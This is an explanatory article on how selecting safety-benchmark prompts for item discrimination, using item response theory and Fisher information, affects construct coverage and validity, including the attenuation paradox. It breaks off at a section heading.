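# Selecting safety benchmark items for discrimination: what it does to the coverage of the benchmark

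## What item discrimination and construct coverage mean in a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, with a method for scoring the answers, that measures how an AI model responds to harmful requests. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, and running them all on every new model takes time and money. Much of that work doesn't help rank the models, because a prompt can't distinguish between models that all respond to it in the same way. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that six AIR-Bench prompts per model, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, ranked models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order, and it rose to 0.94 with 38 prompts.

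Item discrimination is how sharply a test item separates models that score high on the trait of interest from models that score low. Construct coverage is how well the items represent all the parts of what the benchmark should measure, in the intended proportions. Whether an evaluator can keep only the few dozen prompts that separate the models and drop the other five and a half thousand depends on how these two properties relate, because selecting for discrimination might not preserve coverage.

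### Items, judges and the response matrix

An item is one test prompt or question together with the rule for scoring the model's answer. A judge applies the rule. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyses eight benchmarks, in which the judge is either a second language model, a trained classifier, or a search for matching strings of text.

The scoring rule is part of the item because changing the rule can alter the result as much as changing the prompt. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected answers from 13 open models to the prompts of five benchmarks and scored every answer under each benchmark's rule. The ForbiddenQuestions rule treats almost any answer as unsafe, and it classed 97% of the answers to that benchmark's own prompts as unsafe. The JailbreakBench rule, which requires specific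 harmful details, classed about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. Across all combinations of prompts and rules, swapping the rule moved the models' unsafe rates more than swapping the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though with only 13 models the authors call this suggestive. A prompt can therefore separate models well under one rule and hardly at all under another.

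Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% of them rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. A pass is whatever response the benchmark rewards, usually refusing a harmful request, but in a benchmark of excessive caution, answering a harmless one. A response matrix records these results with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 for each pass or 0 for each fail. Here is a small invented example.

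| | Item 1: nerve agent recipe | Item 2: phishing email, plain request | Item 3: phishing email, framed as fiction | Item 4: phishing email, inside a role-play | Item 5: a private person's home address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
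| Model F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pass rate | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | |
| Upper-minus-lower index | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | |
| Correlation with total | undefined | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.87 | −0.55 | |
| Correlation with total of the other items | undefined | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.77 | |

The pass rate is the share of models that pass. To calculate the upper-minus-lower index, the evaluator sorts the models by total score, selects equally large groups from the top and bottom, subtracts the number of passes in the bottom group from the number in the top group, and divides by the size of one group. Linacre (2002), in *Item Discrimination Indices*, gives 27% of the test-takers as the customary group size, which for six models rounds to two. On item 5, neither of the top two models (A and B) passes, but one of the bottom two (E and F) does, so the index is (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. The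 index ranges from −1 to 1. Following the educational psychologist Robert Ebel, Linacre counts 0.4 and above as high and anything under 0.2 as low.

The item-total correlation uses all six models, not only those at the two ends. It is the Pearson correlation between an item's column of ones and zeros and the column of totals. Each item also contributes to the total, which inflates its correlation. This effect is large on a test of five items. Removing item 2's own score from the total lowers its correlation from 0.55 to 0.11. With hundreds of items, the difference nearly disappears. No correlation can be computed for item 1 because every model has the same score on it.

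Linacre writes that zero or negative discrimination, as in items 1 and 5, "undermines the test". An evaluator who follows that advice and keeps only the two items with the highest index would keep items 3 and 4. On those two, A and B score 2, C and D score 1, and E and F score 0. This is the same order as on the full test, with two fifths of the items.

### The two-parameter model

The classical statistics run two things together. Item 1 has an index of 0 because it is too easy for this group of models, and nothing in the number shows whether it would separate weaker ones. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict each response from the model's trait level and the item's parameters, keeps the two apart. Its usual form in work on safety benchmarks is the two-parameter logistic model, in which the probability that a given model passes a given item is

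$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* (theta) is the model's level on the trait, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. When *θ* equals *b*, the exponent is zero and the model's chance of passing, *P*, is one half. If *b* is large, even fairly safe models tend to fail. The discrimination *a* sets how steeply *P* rises near *θ* = *b*. If *a* is 1, a model one unit below the item's difficulty passes 27% of the time and a model one unit above it passes 73% of the time. If *a* is 3, the same two models pass 5% and 95% of the time, so a single response is good evidence of whether a model is above or below the item's difficulty.

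If the steep item had *b* = −3 instead, with *a* still at 3, models at −1, 0 and 1 would all pass it more than 99% of the time. Its upper-minus-lower index in that group would be about zero, so it would look useless. But it would still discriminate sharply around −3, a level below all the tested models. A model at −4, for example, would pass it only 5% of the time.

The fitting procedure estimates the unknown trait levels and item parameters together from the response matrix. Six models are far too few for this. Item 3 perfectly separates the upper four models from the lower two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that the estimate of *a* for such an item grows without limit unless the analyst constrains it. For item 1, the difficulty estimate falls towards minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items without any variation before fitting because they hold no information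 about differences among the models tested.

The formula also has a single *θ*, so it treats every item as a measure of the same trait. Spagliardi and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their study, because a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes.

### Constructs, reliability and validity

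Psychologists call the property that a test should measure its construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described a construct as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect. Testers cannot directly observe anxiety or a disposition to refuse harmful requests, so they infer it from answers.

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that is not random error. If the reliability is 0.9, a tenth of the variance comes from accidents such as which prompts were included or how the model happened to word its reply. Validity is how well the evidence supports the intended interpretation and use of the score. Numerical examples often use a narrower quantity instead, the correlation between the score and the trait the tester wants to measure. A benchmark of 500 phishing prompts could be extremely reliable, and it might be a valid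 measure of whether a model refuses to help with phishing, but it would be a poor measure of whether the model refuses harmful requests in general. This is why Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, attaches validity to the meaning of the scores and not to the test itself.

The phishing benchmark has the fault Messick calls construct underrepresentation, which means that an assessment is too narrow and leaves out important dimensions or facets of the construct. He describes the opposite fault as construct-irrelevant variance, in which something foreign to the construct, such as reading skill in a science test, affects the scores. The older safeguard against narrowness, which Cronbach and Meehl describe under content validity, is to define a universe of possible items and then sample from it systematically.

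By that standard, the five invented items are a limited sample of harmful requests, but they involve weapons, fraud and privacy. Items 3 and 4 involve only fraud. The shortened test reproduces the ranking perfectly, but an evaluator who relies on it won't learn that five of the six models will give out a private person's address.

Whether this loss matters depends on what the construct was supposed to contain, and benchmark developers often leave that vague. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was said to measure. For safety concepts, model rankings on benchmarks in the same group often correlated only weakly, so a shared label is little assurance that two benchmarks measure the same construct. Full benchmarks also have gaps. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 81% of benchmarks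 covered only predefined, known risks, and about a third stated which risks they left out. A shortened test that agrees with the full benchmark still has the same gaps and may add others.

### Ranking models and deciding about one

People use safety scores to rank models, for example when a customer wants the safer of two or a laboratory wants to know whether this month's version improved on last month's. They also use them to decide whether a particular model meets a standard, such as before release. The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) distinguishes two corresponding interpretations of a score. A norm-referenced interpretation compares a test-taker with a reference group, while a criterion-referenced one compares performance with a defined domain or a cut score, the point on the scale at which the decision changes. For language models in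 general, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, similarly distinguish between ranking all the models, finding the best one, and establishing how good each one is.

Discrimination directly serves the first purpose but can be irrelevant to the second. Suppose a regulator allows the release of a model only if it refuses requests for chemical weapons. The only relevant item in the invented matrix is item 1, though a real standard would need many such items. Its discrimination index is zero because all six models pass it, yet that result is the information the regulator needs. If the standard instead concerned private data, models A and B would both fail, even though they are at the top of the ranking.

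Even on the full test, a total score hides such cases. E and F both have 2 points, but E refuses the plain phishing request and gives out the address, while F does the reverse. This difference matters because release decisions often depend on particular behaviours. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, point out that a composite of several behaviours can rank models on overall safety but cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular behaviour.

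### Loss of resolution and loss of content

The worry that selecting for discrimination narrows a benchmark contains two claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

First, selection can reduce how finely the score resolves the trait, even if every item measures the same thing. Together, the three phishing items give A and B 3 points, C and D 2, E 1 and F 0. After selection only items 3 and 4 remain, and E and F tie at 0. Item 2 was the only phishing item that separated them, but it had the lowest discrimination index of the three because the index compares the top group with the bottom group and ignores differences within each. In an extreme version of this problem, which classical test theory calls the attenuation paradox, items discriminate so sharply that they repeat one another.

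The second claim is that selection can remove parts of the construct, as it removed weapons and privacy here. This can happen only if the benchmark has several parts and the items in some parts discriminate less among the models being tested than the items in others.

A benchmark can discriminate well between models but have poor coverage, or the reverse. Three hundred phishing prompts, ranging evenly from blunt to heavily disguised, would detect small differences between models but cover only one kind of harm. One prompt from each of the 314 AIR-Bench categories would include every category, but if the prompts all discriminated sharply at the same level of difficulty, they would do little more than sort the models into two groups. Perlitz and colleagues studied HELM, a broad benchmark of language-model abilities divided into test scenarios. They found that randomly cutting each scenario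 to a tenth of its examples barely changed the model rankings, whereas choosing different scenarios would quite likely have changed them. This suggests that reducing one kind of content has a different effect from removing it entirely. However, their data concern capabilities, and random cuts alter a benchmark less than selection for discrimination does.

An evaluator can look for a loss of resolution in the response matrix. A loss of content may not show up there, because the matrix records passes and fails, not what the prompts were about. To check for it, the evaluator has to compare the surviving items with a blueprint, a written specification of how many items each part of the construct must receive.

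## How safety benchmarks are shortened by keeping the most discriminating items

To shorten a benchmark, an evaluator needs results from models already tested on every item, called the calibration cohort. The evaluator uses their responses to estimate how difficult and how discriminating each item is, then gives new models only the most informative items. Spagliardi et al. and Fonseca Rivera et al. both applied this procedure to safety benchmarks in 2026 and compared it with picking items at random.

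### From responses to item parameters

Evaluators can sometimes reuse published responses. Spagliardi and colleagues took the results for four of their six benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety evaluations. The other two were multiple-choice tests, which they ran themselves on 29 models, paying about $100 for some 370,000 responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, with one response per model per item.

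The evaluator then converts every judgment to 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). When a judge grades answers by severity, Spagliardi and colleagues count only the safest grade as a pass. A mildly harmful answer and a very harmful one both become 0, so the rest of the procedure can't take into account how serious a failure was.

The next step is to remove items without variance. If a share *p* of the models pass an item, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and Spagliardi and colleagues discard items where this is 0.01 or less. In a cohort of 82 models, the variance is 0.012 if just one model's result differs from the rest, so in practice the rule removes only items that all the models pass or all fail. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their initial 5,255 items because they had no variation or no usable answers.

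Fitting the two-parameter model to the remaining matrix gives each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. There are far more items than models, so both teams add priors, which are assumptions about plausible parameter values that pull extreme estimates towards the middle. Even with these priors, the discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted. Selection depends on this spread, because if all items had the same *a*, an evaluator could only choose them by difficulty.

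### Fisher information

Fisher information is the precision that an item adds to the estimate of a model's trait level. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where *P* is the chance that a model at level *θ* passes the item. The formula is a ratio of signal to noise. The signal is how fast *P* changes as *θ* changes, which is the slope of the curve, *aP*(1 − *P*). The noise is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result, *P*(1 − *P*). Squaring the slope and dividing it by the variance gives *a*²*P*(1 − *P*).

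An item's information is highest where the model's level equals the item's difficulty. At that point, *P* is one half and *I* is *a*²/4. The values below are calculated from the formula.

| Distance between the model's level and the item's difficulty | Information if *a* = 1 | Information if *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

When a model's ability matches the items' difficulty, one steep item gives as much information as nine flat ones, but when the model is two units away, it gives only about a fifth as much as a single flat item. A high *a* is therefore a reason to keep an item only if some models of interest are near its difficulty.

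The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated trait level is roughly one divided by the square root of the sum. For items at the model's level, sixteen with *a* = 1 give a standard error of 0.5, and two with *a* = 3 give 0.47. This is why a short test can be nearly as precise as a long one. Adding the information assumes, however, that a model's responses to different items are independent once *θ* is fixed. Two near-copies of one prompt violate this assumption, and adding their information would wrongly count the second copy as new evidence.

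### Choosing a fixed subset

The simplest rule that Spagliardi and colleagues tried sums each item's information over all the models in the calibration cohort and keeps the items with the highest totals. This total-information rule favours items at the levels where most of the models are. It keeps adding items there even after the items already selected measure those models well.

Their marginal-information rule corrects for this. It builds the test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. Suppose the items chosen so far provide 4 units of information about model X and 0.25 about model Y, which gives standard errors of 0.5 and 2. One candidate item would add 1 unit for X only, and another would add 0.5 units for Y only. The total-information rule selects the first because it adds more information overall. But the first item would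 lower X's standard error by only 0.05, while the second would lower Y's by 0.85, so the marginal-information rule selects the second.

A variant of the marginal rule sorts the items into four groups by difficulty and takes items from each group in turn. This spreads the test over levels of difficulty but does nothing to spread it over kinds of harm. Spagliardi and colleagues also adapted two methods that don't need a fitted model. DISCO ranks items by the entropy of their pass rates, a measure of disagreement that is highest when half the models pass. Anchor Points groups items with similar response patterns, keeps one from each group, and weights it by the group's size. All five methods use only the response matrix.

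### Choosing items adaptively

In adaptive testing, the evaluator chooses each next item based on the model's responses so far. The safety studies adapted this method from work on capability tests. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated item parameters from the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, then used the items to track other models through training. Spagliardi and colleagues use this adaptive procedure, called Fluid Benchmarking.

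The evaluator starts by assuming that the new model is average, with *θ* = 0, gives it the item with the most information at that level, and estimates *θ* again from the response. If the item has *a* = 3 and *b* = 0 and the model passes, the estimate rises only to about 0.52, because the evaluator also assumes in advance that most models are close to average. The next item is the one with the most information at 0.52. If the model had failed, the estimate would have dropped by the same amount and the next item would probably have been easier. The evaluator repeats this for a set number of items. Hofmann and colleagues also tried stopping once the standard error was small enough, which took from about 20 items to more than 80 in one training run.

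The evaluators tested validity by measuring how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. With ten random items and ordinary scoring, the prediction was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring ten random items with the fitted model reduced the error to 14.1 places, and using ten adaptive items reduced it to 10.1. More than half of the improvement therefore came from the scoring method, and the rest came from the choice of items.

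### How closely short tests reproduce the full ranking

Spagliardi and colleagues used six benchmarks, each with between 100 and 11,435 items and results from 29 to 82 models. For each benchmark, they set aside ten models at random, used the rest to calibrate the items and choose the subsets, and then ranked the ten models on the short test. They repeated this for 70 to 100 random splits. They measured agreement with the full benchmark as the Spearman rank correlation between the models' results on the short test and the share of all items that each model handled safely.

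The table gives their results for four of the benchmarks. HarmBench consists of direct harmful requests, and SimpleSafetyTests is a short screening suite. The WMDP items are multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons, and a correct answer counts as unsafe.

| Benchmark (all items) | Items kept | Adaptive | Fixed, marginal information | Fixed, total information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
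| AIR-Bench 2024 (5,694) | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | 38 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| HarmBench (400) | 9 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (100) | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| | 63 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| WMDP, biology (1,273) | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | 234 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Careful selection helps when the test is very short. On AIR-Bench, six adaptive items are much better than six random ones, but with 38 items the difference is only 0.01. On HarmBench, random selection does as well as adaptive selection at both lengths. On SafetyBench, the largest of the six benchmarks, random selection was the first method to reach 0.90.

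Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that random selection catches up on AIR-Bench because the benchmark has few highly discriminating items and a larger random sample is more likely to include them. This can't be the main reason, because a random 38 of the 5,694 items would include, on average, only 0.25 of the 38 most informative. Their other explanation, that the items are largely redundant for ranking models, is more convincing. If most items order the models in roughly the same way, a few dozen of almost any kind will reproduce that order.

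They also tried to predict when selection would help, using the coefficient of variation, which measures how widely discrimination varies within a benchmark relative to its mean. The coefficient is 0.92 on AIR-Bench, where selection helped, and 0.61 on HarmBench, where it didn't. But selection also helped on SimpleSafetyTests, which has the lowest coefficient, at 0.46. They accept that the coefficient is only a rule of thumb.

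These correlations can be high even when many models are ranked incorrectly. If first and second place are swapped in a ranking of ten models, then third and fourth, and so on, every model is in the wrong place, but the rank correlation with the original order is still 0.94. A short test with that level of agreement will separate the top of the table from the bottom, but it may not show which of two similar models is safer.

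Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how accurately a short test predicts the full score, and treated the ranking as secondary. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. They compared the selected tests with random tests that had the same number of items from each benchmark, and used the same statistical conversion to a full-benchmark score for both, so any difference in error comes from the choice of items.

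With about ten adaptive items, the error was 18 to 34% lower than with ten random items on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. The first two benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and the third tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Rankings based on the ten adaptive items correlated with the full rankings at 0.92 to 0.94. With 25 items, the reduction in error was only 4 to 21%. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

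The advantage lasted longer when the target was a combined score for all eight benchmarks. 25 adaptive items had 22% less error than 25 random ones, and it took about 55 random items to match them. Three fixed tests of 25 items each, one for each of the three traits found behind the benchmarks, gave mixed results. Their error was lower than that of random items on the first trait (0.047 against 0.062) and the second (0.041 against 0.048), but nearly the same on the third (0.065 against 0.067).

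The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, where only Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a benefit from selection. Both results could be right, because the studies used different cohorts, different numbers of HarmBench items (296 against 400) and different measures of success. For example, a random subset that happens to be easy raises all the models' scores, which increases the error in the scores but may not change the ranking.

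Random selection can work well on average and still produce a poor subset on a particular draw. *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that this matters because an evaluator normally draws one subset and reuses it for every model. In its experiments on three benchmarks outside safety, the quality of random subsets varied considerably between draws. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) also finds random selection strong but unstable, and its analysis separates out the part of the error that all models share because a subset is easier or harder than the full benchmark. An evaluator with past results can reduce the risk of a poor draw by checking a random subset against them before adopting it, without selecting items for discrimination.

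### The case for shorter tests

Spagliardi and colleagues estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes on the order of 100,000 responses. They recommend item response methods mainly for benchmarks that evaluators will reuse, because the savings on each new model offset part of the cost of the original calibration. If evaluators spent the money they save on running additional benchmarks, the evaluation as a whole could become broader even though each test covers less.

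Fonseca Rivera and colleagues see more frequent testing as the main benefit. If a test costs 97 to 99% less, a developer can run it throughout training and after every change to the system prompt or the model's numerical precision, not only before release. Small laboratories and independent auditors could also afford to test more models.

The money saved by shortening a benchmark varies a lot. The multiple-choice runs by Spagliardi and colleagues cost about $3.50 per model for more than 12,000 questions, so shortening them would save very little. The savings are larger for benchmarks with long answers, paid judges or human reviewers. Calibration adds to the cost, since dozens of models must first take the full test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that calibrated items may not exist for new benchmarks or for safety-critical tasks that require comprehensive coverage. Spagliardi and colleagues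 advise running the full benchmark for a single evaluation or when the benchmark has few items.

An evaluator also has to choose between fixed and adaptive tests. Adaptive tests usually need fewer items, but they give different models different items, so the evaluator may be unable to compare two models' answers to the same prompt. A fixed subset gives every model the same items and works with ordinary evaluation software, but it is somewhat less accurate when the test is very short.

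### What agreement with the full benchmark certifies

High agreement on held-out models is good evidence that the short test would rank similar models in about the same order as the full one. This is enough for some purposes, such as noticing that a new training run has made a model much less safe.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks for language models. It defines compression as getting within some tolerance of the full benchmark's result at a lower cost. It distinguishes this from benchmark repair, in which developers remove faulty questions and expect the results to change. Compression takes the full result as its target, so the short test has to copy any faults in the benchmark too. A close match to the full result is therefore not evidence that the full benchmark was worth reproducing.

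Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give an example of a poor target. They took an unadjusted average of scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, although refusing more requests tends to raise the first two scores and lower the third. Twenty-five adaptive items recovered the ranking on this average with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed the third score, so that refusing more tended to raise all three, and left the benchmarks and their items unchanged. An evaluator might have accepted the original 0.79 without checking what the average meant.

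Hofmann and colleagues checked their method externally by using it to predict ranks on a second benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues omitted this check when they applied the method to safety, because safety benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and do not share one underlying competence. Their objection is reasonable, and the weak correlations that Desai and colleagues found among safety benchmarks support it. But without the check, the only evidence for the shortened safety tests comes from comparing them with the benchmarks they were drawn from.

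A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If every model scored 20 points lower on the short test than on the full one, the correlation would still be perfect. Items that split the cohort evenly have pass rates near 50%, while on many safety benchmarks most models pass most items, so the raw pass rate on a selected subset can make models look much less safe than the full benchmark does. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this by converting results on the short test into predicted full scores. Ling and colleagues warn that a subset that preserves the overall ranking may still distort the gaps between models or reverse the order of models with close scores, and they conclude that no degree of shortening is safe for all benchmarks.

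Agreement with the full benchmark also doesn't show that the short test covers the same content. Six items can come from at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so the procedure can rank a model without any evidence from the other 308. Six random items have the same limit, but a longer random sample will on average contain each category in proportion to its size. Selecting items by information doesn't tend to do this, because the calculation doesn't use an item's category.

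Both teams drew their held-out models from the same pool as their calibration models, so their results provide little evidence about models from a later generation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state explicitly that reproducing the full benchmark with fewer items is not evidence that its scores predict how safely a model behaves once people are using it, or that the chosen items will still be informative about newer models.

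### Separability as a criterion for building benchmarks

Some developers of new benchmarks also select items for discrimination, even though they have no full version to reproduce. They usually call this property separability and measure it with simpler methods than fitting an item response model.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that generates candidate prompts, tries them on a panel of models, and assembles a benchmark from the results. It scores each candidate's separability as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of models that pass. The selection also rewards difficulty, distance from the prompts already chosen, and distance from existing benchmarks, but separability has the largest weight.

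The paper points out that *p*(1 − *p*) is the core of Fisher information, but it lacks the discrimination parameter, so it measures only whether models disagree, not whether the safer ones pass. In the invented matrix of the previous section, five of six models pass item 2 and one of six passes item 5, so both items have a separability of 0.14. But the one model that passes item 5 is near the bottom of the ranking, so the item's discrimination is negative. Rules that use the entropy of the pass rate, including the adapted DISCO method, have the same defect.

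Deniz and colleagues tested their selection on models they had not used to make it. In the safety benchmark, 94% of model pairs had scores more than one percentage point apart, compared with 85% for random subsets of the same pool. Taking the most difficult prompts achieved 93%. The comparison did not measure whether selection had changed the mix of topics. Deniz and colleagues rely on checks made when the system generates prompts for validity, and they state that a benchmark that discriminates but is invalid measures the wrong thing.

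Some evidence suggests that separability and diversity can coexist. In *Automated Safety Benchmarking*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 4,000 items for models that process both images and text. Their selection rule gives a weight of 0.5 to separability, 0.3 to harmfulness and 0.2 to diversity, where diversity combines an even spread over categories with differences in meaning between items. The gap between the safest and least safe model was 70 percentage points with the selection step and 40 without it, while the diversity score stayed at about 83%. However, they started with a pool of around 300,000 images and included diversity in the rule. Someone who cuts an existing benchmark to a few dozen items by information alone has neither a pool that large nor a rule that protects diversity. Zhu, Tian and colleagues gave diversity the smallest weight because changing that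 weight had little effect on the diversity score, which may mean that the score is not very sensitive.

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) judged a finished benchmark by its separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Coverage is the share of the 200 original harmful goals that still have at least one prompt in the benchmark. They compared several ways of choosing 500 adversarial prompts from a larger pool, including these three for single-turn conversations.

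| Selection rule | Prompts that elicit harmful answers (average) | Separability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that succeed against the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each goal in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

Selecting prompts only for success reduced both separability and coverage. A prompt that succeeds against nearly every model can't distinguish between them, and such prompts were concentrated on some of the goals. Taking the best prompts for each goal in turn restored full coverage, and it separated only one fewer of the 45 pairs of models than random selection did. In multi-turn conversations, a rule that first covered every goal and then added the most successful prompts had full coverage and the highest separability, 80.0% against 68.9% for random selection. In these experiments, at least, requiring every goal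 to appear did not prevent the benchmark from separating the models.

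## How higher reliability can lower validity: the attenuation paradox

Items that separate models sharply on one trait also tend to agree with one another, so selecting for discrimination usually makes a test more reliable for its length. Beyond a certain point, however, validity can fall while reliability keeps rising, which is called the attenuation paradox. It is a paradox because higher reliability should make a test more valid. Random error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a score and anything else. In classical test theory, that correlation can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so raising the reliability raises the limit. With a reliability of 0.81, for example, the limit is 0.9.

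### Two possible scores

The psychologist Harold Gulliksen came across the problem in a 1945 paper, where he observed that the variance of test scores is greatest when half the population scores zero and the other half gets full marks (quoted in Engelhard, 1993, *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*). He thought this result obviously undesirable, but the theory of his day gave no reason to reject it. In the same paper, he still advised test makers to use highly correlated items of equal difficulty, with pass rates as close as possible to 50%.

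Ledyard Tucker explained the problem with this advice a year later, in *Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items* (1946). If equally difficult items correlate perfectly, everyone passes either all of them or none, so a hundred items give no more information than one. The test is perfectly reliable, because a second test of the same kind would give everyone the same score, but it can't distinguish between people with the same score. Tucker calculated that scores on a 100-item test follow the trait most closely when the items correlate with one another at less than 0.3.

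Jane Loevinger named the paradox in 1954. She called a test property paradoxical if increasing it does not always increase validity, and she objected to building test theory on such a property.

### Deriving the paradox

Lord's *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) gives general formulas for a test's reliability and its correlation with the trait. These simplify in the case Gulliksen recommended, where all *n* items have a pass rate of 50% and the same relation to the trait.

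Suppose the trait *θ* has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among the models. On each item, a model has a response tendency

$$x = r\theta + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$$

and it passes if *x* is above zero. Here *e* is random noise with the same distribution as *θ*, drawn independently for each item. The loading *r* is the correlation between the tendency and the trait. If *r* is 0, the result is pure chance, and if *r* is 1, the trait alone decides it. A higher loading means a steeper item. The discrimination *a* of the two-parameter model is roughly 1.7*r*/√(1 − *r*²), so a loading of 0.5 corresponds to an *a* of about 1.

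The tendencies on two different items share only the trait, so they correlate at *r*². For two normal variables with that correlation, the probability that both are above zero is 1/4 + arcsin(*r*²)/2π. If the two results were unrelated, the probability would be 1/4, so the rest is their covariance. Each result has a variance of 1/4, and dividing the covariance by this gives the correlation between two items:

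$$c = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r^2)$$

Reliability is the correlation between the score on this test and the score on a second test with *n* items of the same kind:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{nc}{1+(n-1)c}$$

For validity, the covariance between the trait and one item's result is 0.399*r*, so for the total score it is 0.399*rn*. The standard deviation of the total score is half the square root of *n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*). Dividing the first by the second gives

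$$\text{validity} = \frac{0.798\,r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)c}}$$

The table shows the results for a long test and a short one.

| Loading *r* | Approximate *a* | Correlation between items | Reliability, 100 items | Validity, 100 items | Reliability, 10 items | Validity, 10 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
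| 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 5.2 | 0.72 | 0.996 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |

With 100 items, validity peaks at 0.973, when the loading is about 0.59 and the items correlate at 0.23. This agrees with Tucker's result. Beyond that point, steeper items make the test more reliable and less valid.

Steeper items contain less noise, which raises validity. But they all divide the models at the same place, so as the items get steeper, more models get nearly full marks or nearly zero. According to Lord, the distribution of error-free scores is roughly bell-shaped at a loading of 0.45. At 0.707 every score is equally common, and above that the models cluster at the two ends.

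Adding items averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the piling up, so the best loading is lower for a longer test. With an unlimited number of items, validity would be 0.995 at a loading of 0.5 but only 0.96 at 0.8. In a short test, noise is the bigger problem, and with ten items validity keeps rising until the loading reaches about 0.82 (an *a* of about 2.4). An evaluator who picks ten items with loadings of 0.8 from a benchmark where 0.5 is typical raises the validity of a ten-item test from 0.81 to 0.90, even if all ten have the same difficulty. The paradox therefore matters less for a heavily shortened benchmark than for a long one, unless the items are extremely steep.

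The limit case also depends on the items having equal difficulty. Suppose an evaluator replaces the hundred identical items with nine perfectly steep ones that have pass rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. Each model passes every item below its own level and fails every item above it, so its score shows which tenth of the population it belongs to. The reliability is still 1, but the validity rises to 0.97, about as high as a hundred equally difficult items reach at their best loading. Since both tests are perfectly reliable, an evaluator can't use the reliability coefficient to determine which is the better measure.

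### How psychometricians replied

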